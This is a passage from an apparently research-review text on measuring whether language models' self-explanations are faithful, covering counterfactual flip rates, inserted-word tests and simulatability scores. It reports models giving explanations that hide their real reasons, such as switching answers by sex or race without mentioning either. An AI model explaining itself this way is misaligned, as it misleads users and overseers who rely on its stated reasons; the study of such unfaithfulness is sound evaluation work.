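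It is unclear why e-SNLI suits Qwen better. Part of the reason may be that one direction of the task is easier than the other. Almost any change to a paragraph will stop a statement from following from it, but making a statement follow takes a specific addition. A model that initially answers "yes" more often would therefore have more easy edits to make, and would score higher without explaining itself any better.

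The prompt changes which model scores higher in only one of the eight rows. On reviews, Qwen 72B beats Llama 70B by 94.0% to 82.4% under the baseline prompt, but loses by 84.9% to 96.0% when the models can see the chat history. In numbers of reviews, Qwen falls from 187 to 169 and Llama rises from 164 to 191. The margin of error on each gap is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, even though this comparison was picked from several. Both prompts ask for the same kind of edit, so the reversal comes from how the researchers asked for it.

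### Splitting the variation in the 60 flip rates

Picking out reversals doesn't show how much they matter overall. The study doesn't break down its flip rates by source of variation, so the split below is a separate calculation from its published figures, using the division into main effects and interactions introduced earlier.

Write $x_{mtp}$ for the flip rate of model $m$ on task $t$ with prompt $p$, and use a bar for an average over whatever the subscript leaves out. Then

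$$x_{mtp} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_t - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{mt} - \bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_t + \bar{x}) + (x_{mtp} - \bar{x}_{mt})$$

The terms after the overall mean are the model effect, the task effect, the model-by-task interaction and everything that involves the prompt. Take Llama 8B on reviews under the baseline prompt, with a flip rate of 79.9%:

1. The mean of all 60 flip rates is 63.4%.
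2. Llama 8B averages 76.7% over its six conditions, so its model effect is +13.3.
3. Reviews average 59.8% over all models and prompts, so the task effect is −3.5.
4. These three numbers add up to 73.2%, but Llama 8B in fact averages 90.0% on reviews, so the interaction is +16.8.
5. Under the baseline prompt it scored 79.9% and not 90.0%, so the prompt part is −10.1.

Splitting all 60 flip rates this way, then squaring the parts and adding them up, gives a sum of squares for each source. These sums add up to the total sum of squares because every model did both tasks under every prompt. The table gives the results for all ten models, then for the six with at least 7 billion parameters, using means recalculated for those six.

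| Source of variation | Ten models: sum of squares | Ten models: share | Six models: sum of squares | Six models: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.67 | 85% | 0.117 | 36% |
| Task | 0.07 | 1% | 0.000 | 0% |
| Model by task | 0.62 | 11% | 0.137 | 42% |
| Everything involving the prompt | 0.11 | 2% | 0.070 | 22% |

Across all ten models, faithfulness seems to depend mainly on the model and very little on the prompt. Among the six larger models, however, the model accounts for about a third of the variation, the interaction between model and task for more than that, and the prompt for more than a fifth.

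The prompt has about the same effect on the larger models as on the full set, with a typical deviation of 4.3 points among all ten models and 4.4 among the six largest. But the typical spread between models falls from 28 points to 6 when the four smallest are removed, so the prompt accounts for a larger share of the variation among the remaining six. Adding a model that almost never flips its answer widens the spread between models, which will make any score look as though it depends mainly on the model.

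Which set of shares is relevant depends on the models being compared. The ten-model split is useful to someone deciding between a 1B model and a 70B model, and the six-model split to someone choosing among reasonably capable models. The second choice is more common, since few people would rely on a 1B model's account of its decisions.

The prompt share also includes noise. With 199 reviews, a flip rate of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If these errors were independent across prompts, they would account for roughly a tenth of the prompt share among the six larger models. The true figure is probably lower, because all three prompts used the same reviews. Even if all the variation between prompts on e-SNLI were also noise, about three quarters of the prompt share would remain. About 5 of its 22 percentage points come from one prompt being better in every case, and the rest comes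 from prompts that raise some flip rates and lower others.

A bigger weakness of the six-model split is that, with so few models and only two tasks, one unusual model can change the conclusion. The model-by-task share depends mostly on Llama 8B, whose figures are 90% on reviews and 63% on e-SNLI. Without that model, the model-by-task share falls from 42% to 7%, and the shares for the model, the task and the prompt become 44%, 14% and 35%.

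The same instability shows up in Kishore's coefficient $G$, which estimates how far a score from one task and one prompt carries over to others. $G$ is about 0.75 for all ten models but 0 for the six larger ones, where the estimated variance between models is slightly negative and so counts as zero. Leaving out Llama 8B raises the larger models' $G$ to about 0.4. These data strongly support a difference between very small models and the rest, but they aren't enough to determine whether the larger models have a stable order.

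### What asking for a rationale first did

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asking for a rationale first did not consistently improve faithfulness. It raised the flip rate above the baseline in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 9. The average flip rate was 0.618 for the baseline, 0.629 for rationale first and 0.654 for chat history. The paper's abstract also says the improvement is not consistent, but its discussion states that the rationale-first prompt lowers faithfulness, which these flip rates do not support.

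The discussion is better supported if the comparison is with chat history. The rationale-first prompt scored lower than chat history in 13 combinations, higher in 6 and the same in one. But chat history adds the earlier exchange and leaves out the list of words, so the baseline is the better comparison for judging the rationale's effect.

Compared with the baseline, the drop is consistent only for the three largest Qwen models:

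| Change in flip rate from baseline to rationale first, in points | Reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | −7.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 32B | −9.6 | −4.4 |
| Qwen 72B | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Llama 8B | +13.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama 70B | +7.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +16.1 | +5.4 |

Restricting edits to the listed words is a plausible cause of the drop. A model can miss more cues in a long review, as happened with the Ned Kelly review, and this prompt doesn't let it change the ones it missed. That would explain why the large Qwen models had a bigger drop on reviews than on the short sentences of e-SNLI. Their edits also became smaller in all six cases. But Llama 8B and 70B also made smaller edits to reviews under this prompt, and those edits flipped more of their answers. The restriction therefore can't fully explain the drop unless the Llama models were better at choosing which words to list.

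The rationale-first prompt has a more uniform effect on how plausible the explanations look. It produced the highest share of edits on human-marked evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations. For Qwen 32B on reviews, that share rose from 43% to 60% while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%, which is the pattern the study warns about. The warning does not hold for Llama 8B on reviews, where the same change of prompt raised both the share of edits on marked evidence, from 36% to 46%, and the flip rate, from 80% to 94%.

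### Asking for the smallest edit that works

All three prompts in that study include a request for minimal changes, so the study can't show what happens without one. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models both ways. Under one prompt, the model only had to revise the input so that its answer would change. Under the other, it had to make the smallest such revision, one that would "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary".

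The researchers used small tables of data instead of prose so that they could define the smallest edit exactly. Each model judged whether a person earned more than \$50,000, whether a house cost more than \$1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. The inputs had two to four features, such as age and education, each with a fixed list of values, so the researchers could collect the model's answer for every possible input (1,600 for houses). They could then look up whether an edit changed the answer and find the smallest edit that would have changed it.

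They measured the size of an edit by Gower's distance, which is the average change across the features, each divided by its full range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

Here $z$ is the original input, $z'$ is the edited input and $p$ is the number of features. Each house has four features, and the number of bedrooms ranges from one to five. Adding one bedroom therefore changes that feature by a quarter of its range, so the distance is 0.25 / 4, or about 0.06. The minimal prompt included an explanation of this measure.

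Instructing models to make a minimal edit lowered the flip rate for every model on every dataset. Each cell below shows the flip rate without that instruction, then with it.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5% → 50.0% | 100% → 14.8% | 100% → 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 10.3% | 100% → 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.0% → 10.5% | 91.9% → 12.8% | 93.7% → 33.7% |
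| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.5% → 10.3% | 77.5% → 21.4% | 91.3% → 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.5% → 67.1% | 99.9% → 18.4% | 100% → 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% → 51.5% | 100% → 19.3% | 100% → 19.2% |
| o3 | 100% → 49.6% | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 31.8% |

The average over all 21 cells falls from 97% to 28%. No change of prompt in the study of Llama and Qwen has nearly as large an effect, though the demand also makes the task harder. Without the demand, a model can succeed by making an extreme edit. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over \$1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit will almost certainly work, and the model doesn't need to know where its own threshold lies to make it.

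With the minimal prompt, the models usually changed too little to cross the threshold. When an edit did work, it was usually close to the best one. On heart disease, o3's successful edits overshot the nearest working input by an average of 0.02 with the minimal prompt, compared with 0.50 without it, which is half the largest possible distance. The models also found the exact smallest edit more often, in 15% of cases on average, up from 3%. The flip rate fell by 69 points with the minimal prompt, and on its own it doesn't show these improvements.

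The evidence goes against several simpler explanations for the failures. The reasoning model o3 could apply Gower's distance, since it always picked the nearest of four houses when the researchers tested it on that measure alone. Llama 3.3 70B's answers on income were also stable, and 91% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. An explicit plan for predicting its own answers raised DeepSeek-R1 70B's flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

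Rewording the request also made little difference. The researchers had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt and tested Llama 3.3 70B on house prices with all of them. Its results varied only slightly, and no version produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Madsen and colleagues likewise found that small changes in wording made little difference with Llama 2 70B.

Requiring a minimal edit also affects the ranking. Without that requirement, five of the seven models score above 99% on every dataset, so there is almost nothing to rank. With it, the order depends on the dataset. From income to heart disease, Claude Sonnet 3.7 falls from first to sixth, GPT-4.1 falls from second to last, and DeepSeek-R1 32B rises from sixth to first. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. That doesn't contradict the size effect in Llama and Qwen,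 because the smallest model they tested has 27 billion parameters, and the effect had mostly levelled off by that size.

Llama 3.1 70B flipped 82% to 96% of its answers on film reviews when the prompt asked for minimal changes, yet Llama 3.3 70B flipped only 10% to 25% on the tables. The difference probably comes from what "minimal" means in each case. In a review, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", which changes one word but shifts the sentiment far more than is needed to flip the verdict. A measure of how much text has changed doesn't capture that excess. In a table, the model has to name the number at which its answer changes.

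Medical questions fall somewhere in between, because the edits are in prose but the target is specific. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 US medical licensing questions and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a particular other option correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. Google's medical model MedGemma 27B succeeded in 63% of its attempts, and the other five averaged 18%. In one success, MedGemma raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of the blood thinner heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with inflamed bowels from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

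These rates are not directly comparable with the flip rates above. An edit also counted only if an automated judge found it plausible and limited in scope, and no clinician checked those judgments. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small, realistic change.

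## Inserted-word tests on 75 models and the effect of requested length

In an inserted-word test, researchers add a word to the input, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether its explanation mentions the word. Because the researchers choose the change to the input, the test works on explanations in free-form prose, unlike a self-consistency check.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 75 models, 41 of them under 20 different prompts, in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. Their two main findings are that asking for shorter or longer explanations changes the scores and that larger models score higher. ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists the final version as *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*.

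### Four words added to odd sentences

In ComVE, one of the study's datasets, the model sees two sentences and has to say which one violates common sense. Given "Japan is the main currency used in Yen" and "Yen is the main currency used in Japan", Qwen 2.5 72B correctly picked the first. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Yen is the main currency silently used in Japan", the model picked that one instead and explained that currency "is not used silently". The explanation mentions the word that changed the answer, as a faithful explanation should.

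In another pair, one sentence claims that summers are always rainy and the other that they are always cold. Qwen 2.5 72B picked the rainy sentence with a probability of 69%. When the researchers changed "summers" in that sentence to "tragic summers", the model switched to the cold sentence with near certainty. It explained that summers are typically warm, not cold, which is sensible but doesn't mention "tragic", the word that changed the answer.

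A faithful explanation should also leave out words that make no difference. The table adds two examples of such words from the same model.

| | The answer changed | The answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation mentions the word | "silently" used in Japan | "unconvincingly" molded metal |
| The explanation omits the word | "tragic" summers | a "patronising" yogi |

In the "unconvincingly" example, the model had to choose between a sentence about metal chocolate bars and one about metal bars, and it picked the one about chocolate bars both times. The prompt asked for a very comprehensive explanation, and the model discussed both sentences and quoted the added word. In the "patronising" example, it picked the sentence in which a woman is a yogurt and explained only that yogurt is a food.

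A program counts an explanation as mentioning the inserted word if it contains that word or another with the same stem. This misses synonyms and includes mentions that explain nothing. For example, one ComVE pair consists of "A mouse is an input device" and "waiting in line is for patient people". Adding "Unfalteringly" to the second sentence made Qwen 2.5 72B switch its answer to the first. Its explanation contained "Unfalteringly" only because it quoted the whole second sentence, which it called logical, but the program still counts this as a faithful mention. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

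### From the original test to phi-CCT

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* introduced the inserted-word test in 2023, using a much older model, T5-base, fine-tuned on explanations written by people. It reports unfaithful explanations for up to 59% of a dataset's examples, after trying both random words and words from an editing model trained to change answers. Explanations omitted words that changed the answer more often when the words were random than when the editing model supplied them, possibly because the random words were rarer. The four types of model compared had similar results and no consistent ranking.

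Let $I = 1$ if the inserted word changes the model's answer and $0$ if it doesn't, and let $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions the word and $0$ if it doesn't. The original counterfactual test (CT), scored so that higher is better, is

$$\text{CT} = P(M = 1 \mid I = 1),$$

the share of influential words that the explanations mention. It ignores the right-hand column of the table above, so a model can get a perfect score by repeating its entire input as the explanation. Siegel and colleagues prove this with a model that answers at random and recites the input. Its answer often changes by chance after an insertion, and the recital always includes the new word, so it scores 1. Yet its explanations contain no information about which words mattered.

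Milder versions of this occur in real explanations. One model had to judge whether two people walking by a fence were going for a walk. When the researchers changed "fence" to "corroded fence", the model's probabilities barely changed, and it gave the same long explanation with "corroded" copied in.

A correlation takes both columns into account. Siegel and Heess (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT) and tried it on Llama 2 models. It measures how far an insertion moves the model's probabilities, even if the top answer stays the same. If $p_j$ is the probability of answer $j$ before the insertion and $p'_j$ the probability after it, the shift is

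$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - p'_j|, \qquad \text{CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(M, D).$$

For "tragic", the two probabilities went from 69% and 31% to 0% and 100%, so $D$ is 0.69. The original test counts a word as influential if it moves a probability from 49% to 51%, because the top answer changes, but not if it moves one from 1% to 49%. The CCT gives the second change far more weight than the first.

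The CCT needs the probabilities behind each answer, which companies often don't release for their proprietary models. Siegel and colleagues therefore introduced a simpler version that only uses whether the answer changed:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(M, I).$$

A model that mentions every inserted word, or none, gets no credit from either correlation, because its mentions don't vary with the words' influence. Phi-CCT accounts for 92% of the variation in CCT among instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) and 94% among pretrained models, which only continue text. In an earlier version of the study, with 62 models, the original test accounted for only 6%. The same explanations can therefore score well on one test and poorly on the other.

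Others have since adapted the design. Sun, for example, tests explanations of why a model is unsure by correlating mentions with the change in the model's uncertainty.

### How the researchers ran it

The 75 models come from 13 families and date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are well behind today's best. Of these, 68 are open models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, forming 34 pairs of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The other seven are proprietary: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and five of Google's Gemini models. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19 of the 34 open pairs, so conclusions about size depend heavily on one developer's models.

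| Dataset | What the model has to do | Test examples | Insertions per example, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 9,842 | 2 |
| ECQA | Answer a common-sense question with five options | 2,194 | 9 |
| ComVE | Say which of two sentences violates common sense | 999 | 20 |

For each dataset, the researchers made 20,000 insertions, placing random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Most random insertions read badly, so they had Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the models under test, judge whether each new sentence still made sense, and kept the top 5%.

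An insertion can also leave a ComVE question without one right answer. After "silently" is inserted, for example, both sentences about the yen are odd. Siegel and colleagues accept this because they are scoring the explanation, and people also want to know why a model made its decision when the input is confusing.

Every prompt includes ten solved examples. The researchers drew new ones for each test question but kept them the same before and after the insertion, and they turned off random sampling. The instruction-tuned models then faced every combination of three choices:

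- explaining before or after giving the answer;
- seeing explanations written by people in the ten examples, or only questions and answers;
- getting one of five length instructions: very concise, concise, comprehensive, very comprehensive, or none.

That makes 20 prompts per dataset. Pretrained models can't follow a length instruction and need example explanations to imitate, so only the order varied for them. The study covers 2,664 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, many more than any study discussed so far.

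### Why asking for a short explanation can raise the score

Qwen 2.5 72B looked more faithful on both CCT and phi-CCT when the prompt asked it to be concise than when the prompt asked it to be comprehensive. The effect was strongest on ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the model's answer. Siegel and colleagues attribute the effect to how a correlation treats rare events.

Let $h$ be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, which is the same as the CT score, and $f$ the share of words without influence that they mention. Let $k$ be the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then

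$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(kh + f)\,\bigl(k(1-h) + 1 - f\bigr)}}$$

Take two invented explainers. The long one mentions 80% of the words that mattered and 20% of those that didn't. The short one mentions 50% and 5%. If half of all insertions change the answer, $k$ is 1 and the scores are

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{\sqrt{1.0 \times 1.0}} = 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5 - 0.05}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 1.45}} = 0.50.$$

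If 1.4% change it, $k$ is 0.014/0.986, or about 0.0142, and the order reverses:

$$\frac{0.119 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.211 \times 0.803}} = 0.17 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.119 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{0.057 \times 0.957}} = 0.23.$$

Counting the words makes the reversal easier to see. Of 20,000 insertions, 280 change the answer and 19,720 don't. The long explainer mentions 224 of the 280 influential words but also 3,944 of the others, so only about 5% of the words it mentions had any influence. The short explainer mentions 140 influential words and 986 others, which raises that share to about 12%. Because so few insertions change the answer, false mentions far outnumber correct ones for both explainers. Of these two, the long one scores higher only when more than about 21% of insertions change the answer.

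So an instruction to be brief could lower a model's phi-CCT on one dataset and raise it on another even if the model explains itself in exactly the same way on both. Anyone who saw only the scores would report an interaction between prompt and task, but it would come entirely from how often random words change the answer. A reversal in phi-CCT is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness unless the hit rate $h$ and the false-mention rate $f$ are also known.

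The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models both explain like the long explainer, but random words change the first model's answers 5% of the time and the second's 1.4% of the time. The first would score 0.31 and the second 0.17. The first would look much more faithful, though its explanations are no better.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses a version of this test as the reward. It deals with the problem by using equal numbers of both kinds of insertion, so that a model cannot get most of the reward by never mentioning the inserted words.

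### A score over several lengths

Siegel and colleagues' own remedy is F-AUROC, which borrows a standard way of scoring classifiers. They treat the explanation as a guess about which words mattered and ask how good the guesses are at every level of detail. Each of the five length instructions gives one point on a graph, with the false-mention rate $f$ on the horizontal axis and the hit rate $h$ on the vertical. The researchers add the point (0, 0) for a model that never mentions the word, (1, 1) for one that always does, and the corner (1, 0) to close the shape. F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains all of these points:

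$$\text{F-AUROC} = \text{area of hull}\,\{(f_1, h_1), \ldots, (f_5, h_5), (0,0), (1,1), (1,0)\}$$

If mentions are unrelated to influence, every point lies near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5. A perfect explainer scores 1. If the two invented explainers were one model under two length instructions, its points would be (0.05, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), and its F-AUROC would be 0.83. This value would be the same whether 50% or 1.4% of insertions were influential, because the calculation does not use $k$.

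F-AUROC is itself biased towards models that follow instructions about length. A model that gave the short explanations whatever the prompt said would have one point instead of two and would score about 0.73. Siegel and colleagues intend this, since a model that can offer different levels of detail is more useful. But the score then combines faithfulness with the ability to follow length instructions, and the models differ in that ability. In one of the paper's examples, Yi 34B, told to be "very concise", wrote 47 words about why a guitarist's audience might not be unsettled. Qwen 1.5 7B, given the same length instruction but also example explanations to imitate, used ten words to explain its answer about a man eating shamefacedly.

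F-AUROC also does not remove the uncertainty that comes with rare events. If only 280 insertions change the answer, a hit rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and more in practice because many of those insertions go into the same few sentences. A user who asks for one explanation gets a result from only one of the five points. F-AUROC describes what a model can do over a range of requests, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting how faithful the answer to a particular prompt will be.

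### Example explanations and explanation order

Example explanations in the prompt also change the scores, and length again seems to be the reason. Siegel and colleagues compared pretrained models, which imitate the human explanations in their prompts, with instruction-tuned models whose prompts contained no explanations. The pretrained models' explanations had the highest phi-CCT on e-SNLI, while the instruction-tuned models' explanations had the highest on ECQA.

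People wrote very different explanations for the two datasets. A typical one for e-SNLI is "A yellow shirt cannot be red." For ECQA, they often explained why the right option was right and then why each of the other four was wrong. On e-SNLI, models that imitated these explanations wrote shorter ones than instruction-tuned models did and mentioned fewer inserted words of both kinds. On ECQA, they wrote longer ones and mentioned more of both kinds. The shorter explanations got the higher phi-CCT on both datasets, as we would expect from the formula when influential words are rare. Instruction-tuned models that were given the human explanations fell in between.

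Most of this apparent crossover interaction between model type and task may arise because the metric gives short explanations higher scores. The researchers found little sign that instruction tuning lets a model mention more of the words that mattered without also mentioning more of those that didn't. It mainly lets users control the length of the explanation.

Explanation order made less difference, and explaining first generally improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues suggest that models may not need to reason before answering common-sense questions. Order does change the probabilities, because a model that explains first usually gives its answer a probability close to 1. This leaves fewer intermediate shifts for the CCT to detect.

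For questions about images, it matters a great deal whether a model explains its answer before or after giving it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to eight models that answer such questions. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, then checked whether the explanations mentioned it and how much the probabilities had changed. Explanations given after the answer had a higher CCT than those given before it in all 16 comparisons.

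| Average CCT over eight models | Explanation after the answer | Explanation before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (multiple-choice questions about photographs) | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE (whether a statement follows from a photograph) | 0.264 | 0.129 |

The average gap hardly shrank, from 0.119 to 0.110, when the researchers kept only the images on which both orders led to the same answer, so differing answers probably explain little of it. A model may find it easier to pick out what supports an answer it has already given. Length could also contribute, if step-by-step reasoning names more irrelevant objects. The two studies use different models, edits and ways of detecting mentions, so it isn't clear which difference makes order matter for images but not for text.

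The image study also shows that yes-or-no scores are not very informative when answers rarely change. Its version of the original test counts an example as a failure only if the answer changes and the explanations omit the object. In a sample of 500 images from SNLI-VE, removing an object changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer 9.4% of the time when the model answered first. A model with that flip rate would score 0.906 even if it never mentioned a removed object. Explanations given after the answer scored about 0.95 on average on both datasets, which still leaves room for many omissions.

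### Size, family and task accuracy

When a prompt asks Qwen 2.5 for more detail, the model mentions more influential words but also more irrelevant ones. A larger Qwen 2.5 model can mention more of the influential words at the same rate of false mentions. On the graph behind F-AUROC, a length instruction moves a model along its curve, while a larger model has a higher curve. Within each family of instruction-tuned models, the larger models had higher F-AUROC.

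This is some of the best evidence so far that faithfulness is a stable property, because the trend has the same direction in many model families and the score doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. Flip rates also rose with size among Llama and Qwen models, though they levelled off at around 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, the published F-AUROC scores are averages over datasets and prompts, so they can't show whether two models of similar size would rank differently on different datasets, as Llama 3B and Qwen 3B did with counterfactuals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which uses another kind of test, reports that the link with size no longer holds above a modest level of capability.

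Faithfulness also depends on more than the number of parameters. Models of the same size from different families can differ considerably in accuracy on the tasks, and every faithfulness metric in the study rises with accuracy, F-AUROC most closely. A more accurate family would therefore tend to give more faithful explanations than a less accurate one at the same model size.

A more accurate model could score higher without any gain in self-knowledge. The paper prints ten randomly chosen e-SNLI insertions that changed a model's answer. In nine of them, the researchers had added the word to the statement the model was judging, and the answer changed to "neutral". For example, one text describes children working at computers, and the statement became "The kids calmly sit in front of computers." A careful human reader would also switch to "neutral" and explain that the text doesn't mention whether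 the children are calm. The model gave that explanation, and all nine explanations used the inserted word or a form of it. In the tenth case, the researchers had added "Bewildered" to the text itself. The answer changed from "entailment" to "contradiction" for no good reason, and the explanation didn't mention the word.

A capable model will more often change its answer for reasons like the first nine, and a weak one for reasons like the tenth. The first kind is much easier to explain, because the model only has to justify its new answer well, and the justification will usually include the word that mattered. As with counterfactuals, a cross-model control would help to separate this from self-knowledge. Researchers could score each model's explanations against the words that influenced a different, equally accurate model.

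Siegel and colleagues raise the same possibility, and stress that all three datasets test common sense, where an accurate model's true explanation is probably also a plausible one. The tests also treat all omissions alike, so leaving out "tragic" counts as much as leaving out a person's sex or race would. A model could therefore score well even if it explained itself honestly except when people would disapprove of its reasons.

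They suggest two kinds of harder task. In one, a question has several reasonable routes to an answer, and the inserted word affects only some of them, so researchers can see whether the model reports the route it took. In the other, the model can reach the highest accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore, which gives it a reason to leave that information out of its explanation.

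## Whether explanations help an observer predict the model

An explanation can mention the word that changed a model's answer and still leave a reader unable to predict the model's next answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proposed a more practical standard, counterfactual simulatability, by which a good explanation lets people infer how the model would answer related questions. For example, if a model explains that it rejected a loan because of the applicant's income, a reader should be able to predict its answer for someone who earns more.

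*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this kind of test with a control. Observers predict each answer first without the explanation and then with it, and the score is how much their predictions improve. The study covers 18 models from five families. Some were among the strongest available in January 2026, though their developers have since released better ones.

### Normalized simulatability gain

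In one of the study's tasks, a model reads a short profile of an employee, including her age, salary and years at the company. It answers whether she is likely to leave soon and explains its answer. Another language model, the observer, then gets the same profile, the answer and a second profile that differs in one or two features. The observer has to predict how the first model will answer for the second profile, even if the observer disagrees with that answer.

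The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables that they turned into prose, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. Both profiles in a pair come from the dataset, which avoids the implausible profiles that editing can produce. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups.

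Let $A_0$ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it, averaged over five observers. The normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

It is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help and negative if they mislead the observers. For Qwen 3 32B, the observers were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them, so

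$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.8144 - 0.7118}{1 - 0.7118} = \frac{0.1026}{0.2882} \approx 0.356.$$

Explanations reduced the number of errors in 1,000 predictions from 288 to 186. This reduction is a net figure, because an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement, so it can rank two models differently than the raw gain does. Explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised observers' accuracy by 7.5 points and those from Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.4, but Opus has the higher NSG because observers predicted its answers better without explanations.

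### Differences between models

Explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models. Each score in the table has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

| Family | NSG, from the smallest or cheapest model upwards |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: 11.0%, 1.7B: 15.8%, 4B: 24.2%, 8B: 29.2%, 14B: 33.9%, 32B: 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 17.5%, 4B: 36.5%, 12B: 33.7%, 27B: 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 32.8%, mini: 34.3%, 5.2: 34.7% |
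| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 26.8%, Sonnet: 33.8%, Opus: 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 30.8%, Pro: 28.4% |

Scores rise with every step in size for Qwen 3. For Gemma 3, all of the increase comes between 1B and 4B, and the proprietary models show no clear trend. Apart from Gemma 3 1B and the three smallest Qwen models, all 14 models score between 26.8% and 36.5%. Size matters most among small models, as it does for the flip rates of Llama and Qwen. This pattern may also explain some of the size trend in the inserted-word tests on 75 models.

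### Datasets on which explanations mislead

NSG varies more between datasets than between models, and dataset scores range from 6.0% on Moral Machines to 42.8% on diabetes. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences. On Moral Machines, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models made the observers' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on Moral Machines (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%). Gemma 3 4B also scored below zero there, despite having the highest overall score of the 18 models.

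The average on Moral Machines is still positive, so some other models' explanations must have helped. Whether an explanation informs or misleads therefore depends on the combination of model and task. Two other combinations, Qwen 3 0.6B on staff turnover and Qwen 3 1.7B on breast cancer, showed no detectable gain.

A small drop in accuracy can produce a very negative NSG if observers were already mostly right. For example, a fall from 90% to 87% would give a score of −30%. The Moral Machines prompt is also unusual because it contains the instruction to "respond with one word only" and then a request for a detailed explanation. This may have affected some models more than others.

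In one dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models spared the women each time, and neither mentioned sex as a reason.

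Scores were also low on BBQ, a set of questions written to expose social bias. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. A language model wrote the second question in each pair, however, which could also have affected the result. Matton and colleagues also found lower faithfulness on socially sensitive questions, with a different test. In the income task, though, seriously misleading explanations were more common when two profiles differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age.

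The study calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. Some observers may have been wrong before reading the explanation, so it didn't necessarily cause every error. Even so, a positive average score does little to protect someone who relies on a single explanation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married woman in an executive job and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed its answer for a black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation hadn't mentioned race or marital status.

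### What three versions of the prompt can show

The researchers tested the effect of wording on one model, Qwen 3 32B, using the heart disease, income and breast cancer datasets. The prompts differed only in the role they gave the model. For heart disease, for example, the role was a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist.

| Role in the prompt | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG (95% interval) |
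|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | 80.5% | 27.4% (23.7 to 30.8) |
| Professional | 71.4% | 79.9% | 29.9% (26.4 to 33.4) |
| Specialist | 71.3% | 78.9% | 26.3% (22.8 to 29.7) |

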